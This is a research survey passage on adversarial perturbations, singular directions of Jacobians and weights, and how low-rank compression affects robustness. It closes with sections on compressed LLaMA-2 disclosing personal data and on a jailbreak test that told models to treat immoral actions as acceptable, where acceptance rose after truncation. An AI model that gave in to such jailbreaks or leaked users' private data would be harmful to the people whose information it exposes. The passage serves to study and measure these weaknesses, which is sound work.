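A perturbation of fixed size changes a layer's output most when it points along the direction the layer amplifies most. If attacks work this way, the small singular directions of the weights are of little use to an attacker. Several experiments on image classifiers support this account, but most of them decompose a matrix other than the weights.

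### The Jacobian

The attacker wants to change the final output, which depends on all the layers together. For a small change δ to an input x,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix that records how fast each output changes with each input number. It can cover the whole network or only the part between the image and a hidden layer. In a ReLU network with three weight matrices,

J(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

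where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that x activates and a 0 for the rest.

The Jacobian's singular directions change with x because the D matrices do, while a weight matrix has the same singular directions for every input. The Jacobian also combines the gains of several layers. Suppose the first layer has gains of 10 and 1 along v₁ and v₂, and the second layer multiplies the resulting outputs by 0.1 and 5, respectively. Ignoring the ReLU, the two layers together have gains of 1 along v₁ and 5 along v₂, so the Jacobian's largest singular direction is v₂, the first layer's smallest. An attack along the direction that the network amplifies most can therefore lie along a small singular direction of a weight matrix.

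### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that change a classifier's predicted label on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the label of an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then brings the total back within a size limit. With 10,000 training images and an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the perturbation changed the predicted label of 78 to 94 per cent of new images, depending on the network.

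To explain this, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, scaled each to length one, and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix fell off much faster than those of a matrix of random unit vectors. A random vector from the span of the top 100 singular directions fooled the classifier CaffeNet on about 38 per cent of new images, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector of the same length from the whole space of about 150,000 dimensions.

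Since the columns are perturbations, the large singular directions here are the ones that many perturbations share, which may not be the ones that the network amplifies most. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, tested amplification more directly. They took the Jacobian from the image to a hidden layer for each of 64 images, stacked the 64 matrices, and looked for the one perturbation that changed the layer's output most across all the images. Because they limited the largest pixel change (the L∞ norm) instead of the perturbation's length, they used a generalised singular vector. They measured the change in the hidden layer with a norm that gives most weight to its largest entries.

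The table shows the generalised singular value and the share of 50,000 images whose predicted label changed, for a budget of 10.

| Hidden layer | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1166, 52% | 785, 60% |
| Third block, first convolution | 2200, 39% | 1275, 33% |
| Third block, second convolution | 3147, 50% | 1601, 50% |
| Third block, third convolution | 6283, 50% | 3064, 52% |

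These attacks are strong for so little data, and even with 16 images the fooling rate on VGG-19 reached 56 per cent. But within a network, a larger singular value did not reliably bring a higher fooling rate. Layers differ in scale, and later layers can shrink a large change before it reaches the output.

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the singular values predict which networks are easier to fool, since ResNet-50 had much smaller ones than the VGG networks and a lower best fooling rate, at 44 per cent. The two VGG networks don't fit this pattern in the layers shown, because VGG-16 has singular values 1.5 to 2 times as large as VGG-19's but a lower best fooling rate. The experiment tried only the top singular vector of each matrix, so it doesn't show how much worse the next hundred would have done.

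### Why a few directions are enough

The later theory in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) decomposes yet another matrix. For a classifier with two classes, let η(x) be the gradient of its score at x, scaled to length one. The matrix is the average of ηηᵀ over the inputs in one predicted class, and its eigenvalues add up to 1. If the largest k of them add up to s, the gradient has an average subspace share of s in the corresponding k directions. A share of at least α² then holds for at least a fraction

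1 − (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

of the inputs. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the fraction is 87 per cent. For those inputs, an attacker confined to the k directions can change the score at least half as fast as an unrestricted one. Where the score is nearly linear, twice the usual budget is therefore enough. In a random set of 100 directions out of 150,000, the gradient's average share is only 0.07 per cent, and the attacker would typically need about 39 times the usual budget.

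Dohmatob and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the fooling rate. The bound depends on the overlap with the gradients and on each input's margin, defined here as the score divided by the length of its gradient. Amplification affects the bound through the margin, because a steeper score puts the boundary closer to the input. The overlap depends on whether different inputs share sensitive directions, which a single Jacobian cannot show.

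They also prove that universal perturbations can exist without any special direction. If the inputs of one class uniformly fill a bounded region of a d-dimensional space, a random vector with about 1/√d the length of a typical input fools the classifier on nearly all of them. For ImageNet photographs, whose average length is about 50,000, this vector would have a length of roughly 130. Since random vectors of length 2000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10 per cent of images, natural images evidently don't meet this condition.

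### Adversarial training as control of the operator norm

The power method, a standard way to find the top singular direction of a matrix J, multiplies a trial vector by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales it, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ², so if two components start equal and their singular values are 10 and 1, their ratio is 100 to 1 after one round and 10,000 to 1 after two. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, pointed out that projected gradient descent does nearly the same thing. It runs the input forward through the network, then propagates a gradient back, which multiplies the gradient by Jᵀ.

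The operator norm of a matrix is the largest output it can produce from an input of size one. When both sizes are L2 norms, this is the spectral norm. Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian at each training input, provided that:

- the budget is so small that no perturbation switches a ReLU on or off;
- the attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits;
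- the attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step keeps only the newest direction;
- each of the two norms is L1, L2 or L∞.

The proof does not cover cross-entropy loss, which adversarial training ordinarily uses, so their experiments are important. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and decomposed the Jacobian from the image to the last hidden layer at each of 200 test images. Adversarial perturbations had a high cosine similarity with the top singular directions, and the similarity fell steadily as the singular values decreased.

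They then compared adversarial training with training that penalised large singular values, choosing penalties that gave the same clean accuracy. Penalising the largest singular value of the Jacobian made the network as robust as adversarial training did, and both methods lowered the Jacobian's singular values considerably. Penalising the largest singular value of every weight matrix barely changed the Jacobian's singular values and made the network only slightly more robust.

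This is the best evidence that the large singular directions of the Jacobian matter, because it includes an intervention as well as a correlation. The default attack used only ten steps, but the conclusions held with more. The networks trained with the Jacobian penalty were closer to linear around the data, which makes it less likely that misleading gradients explain their robustness. The failure of the weight penalty suggests that individual weight matrices may not reliably show which directions an attacker would prefer.

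### Two meanings of a low-rank perturbation

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations are close to low rank. Their theoretical argument uses the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the image. In a linear approximation, the smallest perturbation that turns class y into class k is a multiple of the difference between rows k and y of this matrix. An ImageNet classifier has 1000 classes, so for any one image this perturbation lies in a space of at most 1000 dimensions out of about 150,000. The same holds for each gradient step of an attack, although the space can change between steps. The argument doesn't establish whether the perturbation lies along the larger or the smaller of the Jacobian's nonzero singular directions.

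Liu, Shi and colleagues measured the singular values of images rather than weights, treating the pixels in each colour channel as a matrix. Such a matrix has low rank if it is the sum of a few simple patterns, each the product of one vertical and one horizontal profile. They found that attacks on ImageNet classifiers hardly changed about 70 per cent of the image's singular values. When they rebuilt perturbations from the top 20 per cent of each perturbation's singular values, the median L2 size was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the original attack. So an attacker who uses only simple spatial patterns needs a only slightly larger perturbation, but this doesn't show which singular directions of the weights those patterns follow.

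Attackers who can see only a model's answers can benefit in practice from restricting their random search to patterns learned from another model's gradients. This restriction lowered the median size of successful perturbations against a vision transformer from 1.63 to 1.07.

### A bound on the spectral norm of a compressible matrix

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, come closest to the question of compression because they study the singular values of the weights themselves. They argue that when a few of a matrix's singular values are much larger than the rest, an attacker has a few very sensitive directions to exploit.

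A matrix with h singular values that sum to S is compressible to k directions with error ε if its h − k smallest singular values sum to εS. The spread β measures how unequal the k largest are and is defined by σₖ = (1 − β)σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and σₖ is the kth largest.

1. The largest k singular values add up to (1 − ε)S, and each is at least (1 − β)σ₁. So k(1 − β)σ₁ ≤ (1 − ε)S.
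2. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S ≤ √h ‖W‖F.
3. Combining the two gives σ₁ ≤ [(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] · (√h/k) · ‖W‖F.

For a layer of width 400 with k = 40, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the second is 20/40 = 0.5. The spectral norm is therefore at most 0.9 times the Frobenius norm.

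This is a weak limit, because the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its Frobenius norm. With k = 20 the formula gives 1.8, which rules out nothing. As with the Lipschitz bounds for whole networks, a higher upper bound allows more sensitivity but doesn't cause it. Barsbey and colleagues also give a lower bound, √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖F, which could show that compressibility forces the spectral norm up. In this example 1 − hε² is −3, so the lower bound gives no information. At width 400, it is informative only if ε is below 0.05.

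Direct calculation with these values of k, β and ε shows that the largest singular value must be between 0.16 and 0.30 times the Frobenius norm. In a random 400 by 400 matrix, it is about 0.10 times the Frobenius norm. Concentration therefore raises the spectral norm in this example by a factor of 1.6 to 3, although the published bounds are too loose to prove it.

The comparison holds the Frobenius norm fixed, but truncating a trained model lowers that norm and leaves the largest singular value unchanged. The argument therefore applies to models trained to be compressible, not to models truncated after training.

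To extend the bound to a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the bounds for its layers, with a correction for how well the strongly amplified outputs of one layer match the strongly amplified inputs of the next. The result is an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the loss. They tested it on networks with two hidden layers of width 300 that classified digits as 0–4 or 5–9, and varied the rank of the layers. The bound was about ten times the measured rise in loss, but its correlation with that rise was 0.947. It therefore ranked these networks well, though this doesn't show that it would rank networks with different architectures.

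### Training with a concentrated spectrum

In the clearest experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on the MNIST digits. They penalized the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the first layer, which concentrated its spectrum. After every step, they rescaled the weights to keep the Frobenius norm fixed, so the sum could only fall if the singular values became more unequal. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same sum of squares, but the second pair has a smaller sum and a larger maximum.

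With a stronger penalty, the network kept its clean accuracy under heavier truncation but lost much more accuracy under attack. The adversarial perturbations lay more along the top singular directions of the first-layer weights and changed the hidden representation more, relative to its length.

A similar comparison on CIFAR-10 plotted 100 attacks along the 20 largest singular directions. The attacks used all 20 in an ordinary network but concentrated on a few in the compressible one. Here the matrix is a weight matrix, and the attacks do use its large directions. But the first layer of this network acts directly on the image, and only one layer follows it. The plots also omit the other directions, so they don't show how much of each perturbation lies in the small ones.

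Forcing the layers to have low rank also reduced robust accuracy in a fully connected network with four hidden layers and in ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy fell too. Adversarial training made all the models more robust, but the more compressible ones were still less robust than the others.

Much of the paper's other evidence, including the main results for transformers, concerns neuron compressibility, in which a few rows of the weight matrix dominate the others. The table shows clean and robust accuracy (%) for two pretrained vision models fine-tuned with a penalty that concentrates the weight in a few rows.

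| Penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10 (clean, robust) | Swin on SVHN (clean, robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0, 38.3 | 88.9, 38.4 |
| 0.01 | 89.3, 21.9 | 88.0, 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3, 12.3 | 88.1, 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9, 11.1 | 87.5, 8.3 |

Swin's clean accuracy barely changed, so a test on ordinary images would have missed the loss of robustness. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also became less robust after fine-tuning with such a penalty. Neither experiment tests singular directions, because a matrix can have a few dominant rows without having one dominant singular value. For example, if those rows are perpendicular and equally long, their singular values are equal.

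In the experiment on universal perturbations, raising the overall size of the weights made fully connected networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. Concentrating the weights in fewer rows made the networks more vulnerable to both. This fits the idea that row concentration creates sensitive directions that many inputs share.

In a pruning test on adversarially trained ResNet-18 models, the compressible model kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary model as the researchers removed filters. But it never matched the clean or robust accuracy that the ordinary model had before pruning, so compressibility is useful only if the model has to be pruned heavily. By contrast, a weak form of the usual row penalty, which also shrinks the weights, slightly improved robustness. Penalising the overlap between the strong directions of neighbouring layers improved it too.

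### Penalising the largest singular value

If large gains make a network vulnerable, lowering them should make it more robust. In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) penalise the squared largest singular value of every weight matrix except the last. They leave out the last layer because users of a pretrained network often replace it.

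They justify the penalty with a version of the Lipschitz guarantee that covers only the layers before the last. The smallest successful perturbation is at least as long as the distance from the input's hidden representation to the decision boundary, divided by the largest factor by which those layers can stretch a change near that input. The penalty acts on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is a looser upper bound on that factor.

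To measure robustness, Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 perturbation using an attack that sees only the model's predictions. The results depended on the kind of training:

- On MNIST, leaving out the last layer gave larger distances and a smaller loss of clean accuracy than penalising every layer.
- On CIFAR-10, both versions improved the clean accuracy and robustness of ResNet-18 by similar amounts, mainly by helping images that had been close to the boundary.
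- In training without labels, the average gain was small.
- When they pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, the penalty helped substantially during pretraining but usually hurt robustness during fine-tuning. All versions had a clean accuracy of about 96 per cent.

These gains seem to conflict with Roth and colleagues' finding that penalising the weights barely helps. This may be partly because they compared the penalty with adversarial training, under an attack that had access to the gradients. A modest increase in the smallest successful perturbation can look negligible next to the gains from adversarial training. Yang and colleagues did not make that comparison. The results suggest that penalising the weights is a partial defence that takes little compute, and that penalising the Jacobian at the training data is a much stronger one.

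### Comparing the evidence for large and small directions

The experiments above measured something different from the experiments on vision-language models, in which an attack steers representations towards small singular directions. The two sets of results therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, although they appear to.

| | Evidence for large directions | Evidence for small directions |
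|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Jacobians; first-layer weights | Weight matrices throughout a transformer |
| Vector compared with it | The perturbation of the image | The whole representation under attack |
| Model | Image classifiers | Models that answer questions in text |
| Measure of success | A changed label or lower accuracy | A reply that differs from the clean one |

Both accounts can be true of the same attack. A small change to the image can move a representation deep in the network by a large amount only if it uses directions that the earlier layers amplify, but the change can then arrive in directions that the next weight matrix hardly amplifies. In the linear approximation, an attack that pushes a representation towards a set of that matrix's small singular directions should follow the largest singular directions of PJ, where J is the Jacobian up to that layer and P is the projection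 onto the set.

The type of model matters because an attack on a classifier has to raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's score, whereas a text generator can give a different reply just because it has lost information about the image.

Steering towards the largest singular directions did little damage to Qwen2.5-VL, but this may not count against the large-direction account. The attack raised the share of the whole representation in those directions, which it could do by strengthening the signal already there. A fairer test would maximise ‖W(h′ − h)‖, the size of the change in the output of the weight matrix W, where h and h′ are the clean and attacked representations.

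### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

The accounts make different predictions about the output of a weight matrix inside the network. Suppose a clean representation of length 1 lies along a direction with gain 10, so the output has length 10. If an attack adds 0.3 along another direction with gain 10, the output grows to 10.4 and changes direction. If the attack instead moves 90 per cent of the representation's squared length to a direction with gain 0.1, the output shrinks to 3.2. The relative change in the output is large in both cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring the output's length.

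A stronger test would mix the clean and attacked representations. Experimenters would record both at the input to a feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-VL, before normalisation, and split each into parts along the large and small singular directions of the gate or up matrix. They would then build two hybrids. The first would combine the large-direction part of the attacked representation with the rest of the clean one, and the second would take only the small-direction part from the attacked representation. The model would continue its forward pass from each hybrid.

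If the attack works by amplification, the first hybrid should reproduce the wrong reply without making the matrix's output vector much shorter, and the second should leave the reply nearly unchanged. If adding small-direction components is enough to mask the signal, the second hybrid should reproduce the wrong reply. If the attack works by removing the signal from the large directions, the first hybrid should reproduce the wrong reply, but with a much shorter output vector.

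The test needs a control that uses random changes of the same lengths as the adversarial ones. It should also include an ordinary attack that raises the model's loss, because an attack designed to use the small directions will do so whether or not other attacks need them. Asking the model for both a one-word label and a free description would show whether the result depends on the task.

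## Measuring robustness and safety after low-rank compression

Anyone who truncates a model needs to know whether the smaller model is easier to fool or behaves less safely. Theory gives an exact answer only for a single linear layer.

### A perturbation in one truncated layer

Truncation deletes the part of a perturbation that lies along the removed directions, and the rest passes through the layer as before. The spectral norm stays the same, so the maximum change in the output that a perturbation of a given length can cause is also the same.

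Ordinary inputs also lose whatever they had along the removed directions. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, work out the effect on a network's last layer. Let z be the layer's input, and let d be a vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for its closest rival and 0 for the others. The margin between the two classes is dᵀWz. Keeping only the k largest singular values lowers it by

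s = Σ σᵢ(d·uᵢ)(vᵢ·z), summed over i > k.

The correct class falls behind that rival if s is larger than the original margin. If z has no component along the removed directions, or if the two classes' scores don't differ along the corresponding outputs, s is zero. It can also be negative, in which case truncation widens the margin.

The smallest L2 change to z that reduces the margin to zero is the margin divided by ‖Wᵀd‖. Truncation never increases ‖Wᵀd‖, which helps the defender, but it can raise or lower the margin. For example, if the margin is 3a + 0.5b, where a and b are the input's components along a strong and a weak singular direction, removing the weak direction leaves a margin of 3a. The margin therefore falls if b is positive and rises if b is negative.

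| Input (a, b) | Margin, before → after | Smallest successful perturbation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 → 3 | 1.32 → 1.00 |
| (1, −2) | 2 → 3 | 0.66 → 1.00 |
| (−0.2, 2) | 0.4 → −0.6 | 0.13 → already wrong |

The same cut makes the first input easier to attack and the second harder, and the model now gets the third wrong without any attack. The effect on robust accuracy therefore depends on how many inputs of each kind the data contain.

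Truncation also sets the gain of weakly amplified directions to zero. This hardly matters for a gain of 0.1. If an attack moves 90 per cent of a representation's squared length from a direction with gain 10 to one with gain 0.1, the output shrinks from 10 to about 3.16 with or without truncation. If the attack moves it to a direction with gain 3 instead, the output is 4.25 before that direction is truncated and 3.16 after. Cuts large enough to save storage remove directions with gains like this. Halving the storage of a 4096 by 4096 matrix leaves 3072 directions with zero gain, which gives an attack based on signal loss many more directions to use.

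### Training a network to have low rank

Barsbey and colleagues found a loss of robustness in networks that they had trained to be compressible, not in finished models that they truncated.

In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) studied networks that have low rank from the first step of training. They tracked the condition numbers of the layers in LeNet5, a small digit classifier, while removing 80 per cent of the parameters. The condition numbers grew moderately in the full network and enormously in the low-rank ones. They argue that a few singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters.

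CondLR keeps the singular values of each weight matrix close together. It stores the matrix as USVᵀ, where S is a small r by r matrix. After every training step, it computes the root mean square s of S's singular values and moves any that fall outside the range from s − ε to s + ε to the nearest end, with ε = τs/(2 + τ). This keeps the condition number from exceeding 1 + τ. For s = 1 and τ = 0.1, the range is 0.952 to 1.048.

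The table gives clean and attacked accuracy, in per cent, for the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The attack takes one step under an L∞ budget of 0.006, which is about 1.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Full size | 50% of parameters removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9, 46.4 | | |
| Full rank, all singular values equal (Cayley SGD) | 89.7, 45.1 | | |
| Two thin factors, no constraint | | 90.0, 38.6 | 88.1, 32.3 |
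| Penalty that lowers the rank | | 89.8, 37.4 | 88.5, 30.7 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | | 91.3, 41.6 | 90.5, 42.4 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | | 91.2, 52.1 | 90.6, 37.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | | 90.0, 48.8 | 88.8, 37.9 |

With half the parameters removed, unconstrained low-rank training lowered accuracy by less than one point on clean images but by almost eight points under adversarial attack. Testing only on clean images would therefore have shown almost none of the damage.

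CondLR clearly helps, but the condition number doesn't fully explain why. Networks with a condition number of exactly 1 were less robust than the ordinary network, both at full size and at half size. Letting the singular values differ slightly improved robustness by more than ten points with half the parameters removed, but reduced it with 80 per cent removed. The absolute robustness figures are probably too high, because the perturbation budget was small, the attack was weak, and none of the networks had adversarial training.

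Feng and colleagues make a related argument about pruning individual weights. Moderate pruning lowers an upper bound on the network's local Lipschitz constant, which should help. Heavy pruning can empty whole rows or columns of a matrix, which reduces its rank and makes its condition number infinite. They connect the two quantities with the inequality

½ · L/‖W‖ ≤ κ(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between two class scores and κ is the condition number. As pruning shrinks ‖W‖, they argue, κ has to rise. The inequality doesn't force this in a single linear layer. There L is at most √2 ‖W‖, so the left side never exceeds 0.71, and every condition number is at least 1 anyway. Their experiments are better evidence than this theorem that heavily pruned networks need extra constraints.

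The two papers also define the condition number differently. Savostianova and colleagues count only the nonzero singular values, so truncation lowers their condition number. For example, removing the 0.1 from gains of 10, 1 and 0.1 lowers it from 100 to 10. The lower number is no evidence of robustness, because it no longer limits the relative change in the output for every input. An input of length 1 might have 99 per cent of its squared length along the deleted direction and the rest along the direction with gain 1. Its output then has length 0.1, and a perturbation of 0.01 along the top direction changes that output by 0.1. A 1 per cent change in the input therefore causes a 100 per cent change in the output, ten times what a condition number of 10 would allow.

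### Compressed language models on adversarial text

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about finished language models. It compresses the base version of LLaMA-2 13B with plain truncation (SVD), Fisher-weighted SVD (FWSVD) and BASEL, a method that relearns the singular values on a target task. It also applies plain truncation to Qwen-2.5 7B.

Their retention levels of 70, 50 and 30 per cent are percentages of the sum of the singular values, not of the number of parameters. In a square matrix with a random-looking spectrum, the largest 28 per cent of the singular values make up half the sum. Keeping half the sum would delete 72 per cent of the directions and leave about 55 per cent of the parameters. This is consistent with the description of the 50 per cent models as equivalent in size to one with 7 billion parameters.

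The tests were SST-2 (film reviews), QQP (whether two questions mean the same) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The adversarial sentences came from AdvGLUE++, a collection made with attacks such as TextFooler and TextBugger. Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves robustness, which they measure by the drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial sentences. The final version of their paper gives only the drops for these models, but an earlier version also lists both accuracies. The table shows clean → attacked accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2 13B.

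| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 52.0 → 26.2 | 21.9 → 15.1 | 50.3 → 25.7 |
| SVD, 70% | 89.4 → 72.1 | 35.3 → 18.9 | 33.4 → 31.1 |
| SVD, 50% | 73.0 → 53.4 | 30.7 → 20.7 | 2.2 → 5.4 |
| SVD, 30% | 2.4 → 6.0 | 13.0 → 11.4 | 29.0 → 15.6 |
| FWSVD, 70% | 90.2 → 74.8 | 24.5 → 18.9 | 52.9 → 27.4 |
| FWSVD, 50% | 62.6 → 32.5 | 33.9 → 20.3 | 45.1 → 22.2 |
| FWSVD, 30% | 60.0 → 54.1 | 20.1 → 15.3 | 27.6 → 17.6 |
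| BASEL, 70% | 78.0 → 74.5 | 23.6 → 18.0 | 37.8 → 19.6 |
| BASEL, 50% | 81.7 → 68.2 | 27.8 → 16.6 | 17.1 → 10.7 |
| BASEL, 30% | 22.3 → 22.9 | 12.0 → 10.0 | 31.8 → 14.1 |

(The source has 0.18889 for FWSVD's attacked accuracy on QQP at 70 per cent. Only 18.889 fits the drop that the authors calculated from it.)

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on SST-2 and QQP and 33 per cent on MNLI. Every model scored far below 50 per cent on QQP even without an attack, presumably because many replies were not valid answers. So the experiment partly measures whether a model answers in the expected form.

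The uncompressed row may also be wrong. In the text of the same version, the uncompressed model's accuracy on SST-2 is 92.9 per cent, falling to 74.1 under attack. In that version's table on leaks of training data, the row for the uncompressed 13B model has the same figures as another table's row for the 13B model after fine-tuning on mathematics. The same mix-up could have happened here. If 74.1 per cent is the right baseline, only two of the nine compressed models were more accurate under attack on SST-2, both by less than a point, and plain truncation at 50 per cent lowered accuracy under attack by about 21 points.

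### How the accuracy drop can mislead

Even with the baseline as printed, compression looks safer when judged by the accuracy drop than by attacked accuracy. The drop shrank in 21 of the 27 comparisons, but attacked accuracy rose in only 16. On MNLI, the drop shrank for eight of the nine compressed models, while attacked accuracy rose for two.

The gap between clean and attacked accuracy can shrink just because truncation lowers clean accuracy. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on clean inputs and 60 per cent under attack, and truncation changes these figures to 65 and 50. The gap halves, from 30 points to 15, even though the model now gets fewer attacked inputs right. Dividing attacked accuracy by clean accuracy is misleading in the same way, because the ratio rises from 67 to 77 per cent.

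After plain truncation to 30 per cent, LLaMA-2 13B had an accuracy on SST-2 of 2.4 per cent on clean sentences and 6.0 per cent on adversarial ones, so its accuracy drop under attack was negative. By that measure it improved the most of all the compressed models on this task, although it got 94 per cent of the adversarial sentences wrong.

For Qwen-2.5 7B, Asante and colleagues give only the drops, in percentage points:

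| Task | Uncompressed | SVD, 70% | SVD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 21.9 | 2.3 | 0.015 |
| QQP | 63.4 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| MNLI | 23.7 | 16.2 | 2.3 |

A drop of 0.02 could mean that the attack has stopped working. It could equally mean that the model gives the same reply to every input, or no usable reply at all. The clean accuracies would show which explanation is correct.

A fairer comparison uses only the inputs that both models classify correctly without an attack and counts how many each model still gets right under attack. This separates resistance to the attack from ordinary errors. Evaluations should also report attacked accuracy on the full test set, since the compressed model's errors affect its users whatever the cause.

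Further training can also distort the comparison. Fine-tuning the uncompressed Qwen model on mathematics increased its drop on MNLI from 23.7 to 35.1 points. If a compressed model has had extra training, the original needs the same training before a change in robustness can be attributed to the truncation.

### Attacks made for the model under test

AdvGLUE++ is a fixed set of sentences chosen to exploit other models before the compressed models existed. These sentences may fail against a truncated model merely because truncation has moved its decision boundary, and new perturbations of the same size might still succeed. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness to those sentences, but little evidence of robustness to an attacker with access to the compressed model.

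Asante and colleagues also measured how much an attack changes each layer type's influence on the loss. They multiplied the layer's activations by the gradient of the loss and compared the results for clean and adversarial text. The embedding layer's influence changed most in all eight LLaMA-2 models for which they ranked the layer types. The down matrix was always in the top four, and the attention output matrix came last in seven of the models. The ranking could help in choosing which matrices to protect, but they didn't test this by truncating one type of matrix at a time.

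Research on pruning image classifiers has the same weakness in its attacks. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) reviewed 26 methods that remove weights or whole filters while trying to preserve robust accuracy. Ordinary pruning looks for the weights whose removal raises the loss least. These methods typically use the loss on adversarially perturbed inputs instead:

minimise over m: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

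Here θ holds the weights, the mask m contains a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. There are far too many possible masks to search. Some methods learn an importance score for every weight and remove the weights with the lowest scores, while others shrink the weights during robust training and then remove the smallest.

At most ten of the 26 methods had been tested with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes a version of projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. Most of the others were tested mainly with ordinary projected gradient descent, and three evaluations ran it for fewer than ten steps. Only the evaluation of HYDRA reported robust accuracy at several budgets. *Adversarial Pruning* concludes that such weak evaluations overestimate robustness, and that differences in set-up make the published scores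 hard to compare. It therefore proposes a common benchmark, mainly using ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

These methods remove weights and filters, but the same objective also works for singular directions if m marks singular values instead of weights. Adapting Zero Sum SVD, the method of Abbasi and colleagues, would take less compute. It ranks components by their predicted effect on the calibration loss, and calculating that effect on attacked inputs as well as clean ones would protect components that matter only under attack. It is unclear whether this would work, since the first-order estimate was already unreliable for large cuts on clean text.

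### Personal data, moral judgements and fairness

Low-rank compression also changed other behaviour in LLaMA-2 13B. The first two rows of the table below give the percentage of requests on which the model disclosed personal information, such as a phone number, from earlier in the conversation. The last two give its accuracy in judging whether an action is wrong.

| Test | Uncompressed | SVD 70%, 50% | FWSVD 70%, 50% | BASEL 70%, 50% |
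|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, no examples in the prompt | 5.7 | 47.3, 56.6 | 26.3, 49.2 | 42.0, 42.4 |
| Disclosure, after examples of refusing | 3.3 | 23.6, 29.2 | 13.3, 25.1 | 21.4, 27.3 |
| Moral judgement, no examples | 52.9 | 41.9, 12.8 | 37.8, 13.7 | 38.5, 13.5 |
| Moral judgement, with examples | 63.1 | 64.8, 56.7 | 77.2, 51.0 | 60.4, 59.4 |

Disclosure rose sharply with every compression method, but this doesn't necessarily mean that compression destroyed a learned protection. Without examples of disclosure in the prompt, the uncompressed model refused only 2.4 per cent of requests and disclosed the information in 5.7 per cent, so it usually did neither. The compressed models answered more readily. With such examples in the prompt, the uncompressed model disclosed the information in 33.5 per cent of cases and the compressed models in 29 to 34 per cent.

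Compressed models reproduced less of their training data. Asante and colleagues prompted them with the text preceding an email address in the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, and checked whether they produced the address. With 200 tokens of context, the leakage rate fell from 1.9 per cent to 0.8 per cent or less at the 70 and 50 per cent levels. This appears to benefit privacy, but a model that had lost many rare facts would also leak fewer addresses.

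The moral judgements seem to reflect a reduced ability to follow instructions more than a change of values. The question has only two possible answers, so a score of 13 per cent would mean that the model nearly always chose the wrong one, unless unusable replies counted as errors. For every model at the 50 per cent level, adding examples to the prompt brought scores back above 50 per cent, which is roughly what guessing would achieve.

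Fairness suffered most under heavy compression. Models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the test compared error rates between groups defined by sex, race and age. The largest gap was 0.05 points in the uncompressed model, 4.7 after plain truncation at 70 per cent, and 18.7 with BASEL at 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, BASEL's gap was only 0.07. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap, so the gap should be reported alongside the model's accuracy.

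### Whether truncation removes safety training

These results don't show how compression affects refusals in a chat model, because Asante and colleagues compressed the base version of LLaMA-2, before instruction tuning and safety training. In their jailbreak test, which told the model to treat immoral actions as acceptable, the share of immoral actions that the model accepted rose from 22.3 to 56.4 per cent after plain truncation at 70 per cent, but fell to 0.6 per cent with Fisher-weighted SVD. Six of the nine compressed models never gave a judgement. The earlier version counts this as refusal, but a model that could no longer follow the question would also fail to give a judgement.

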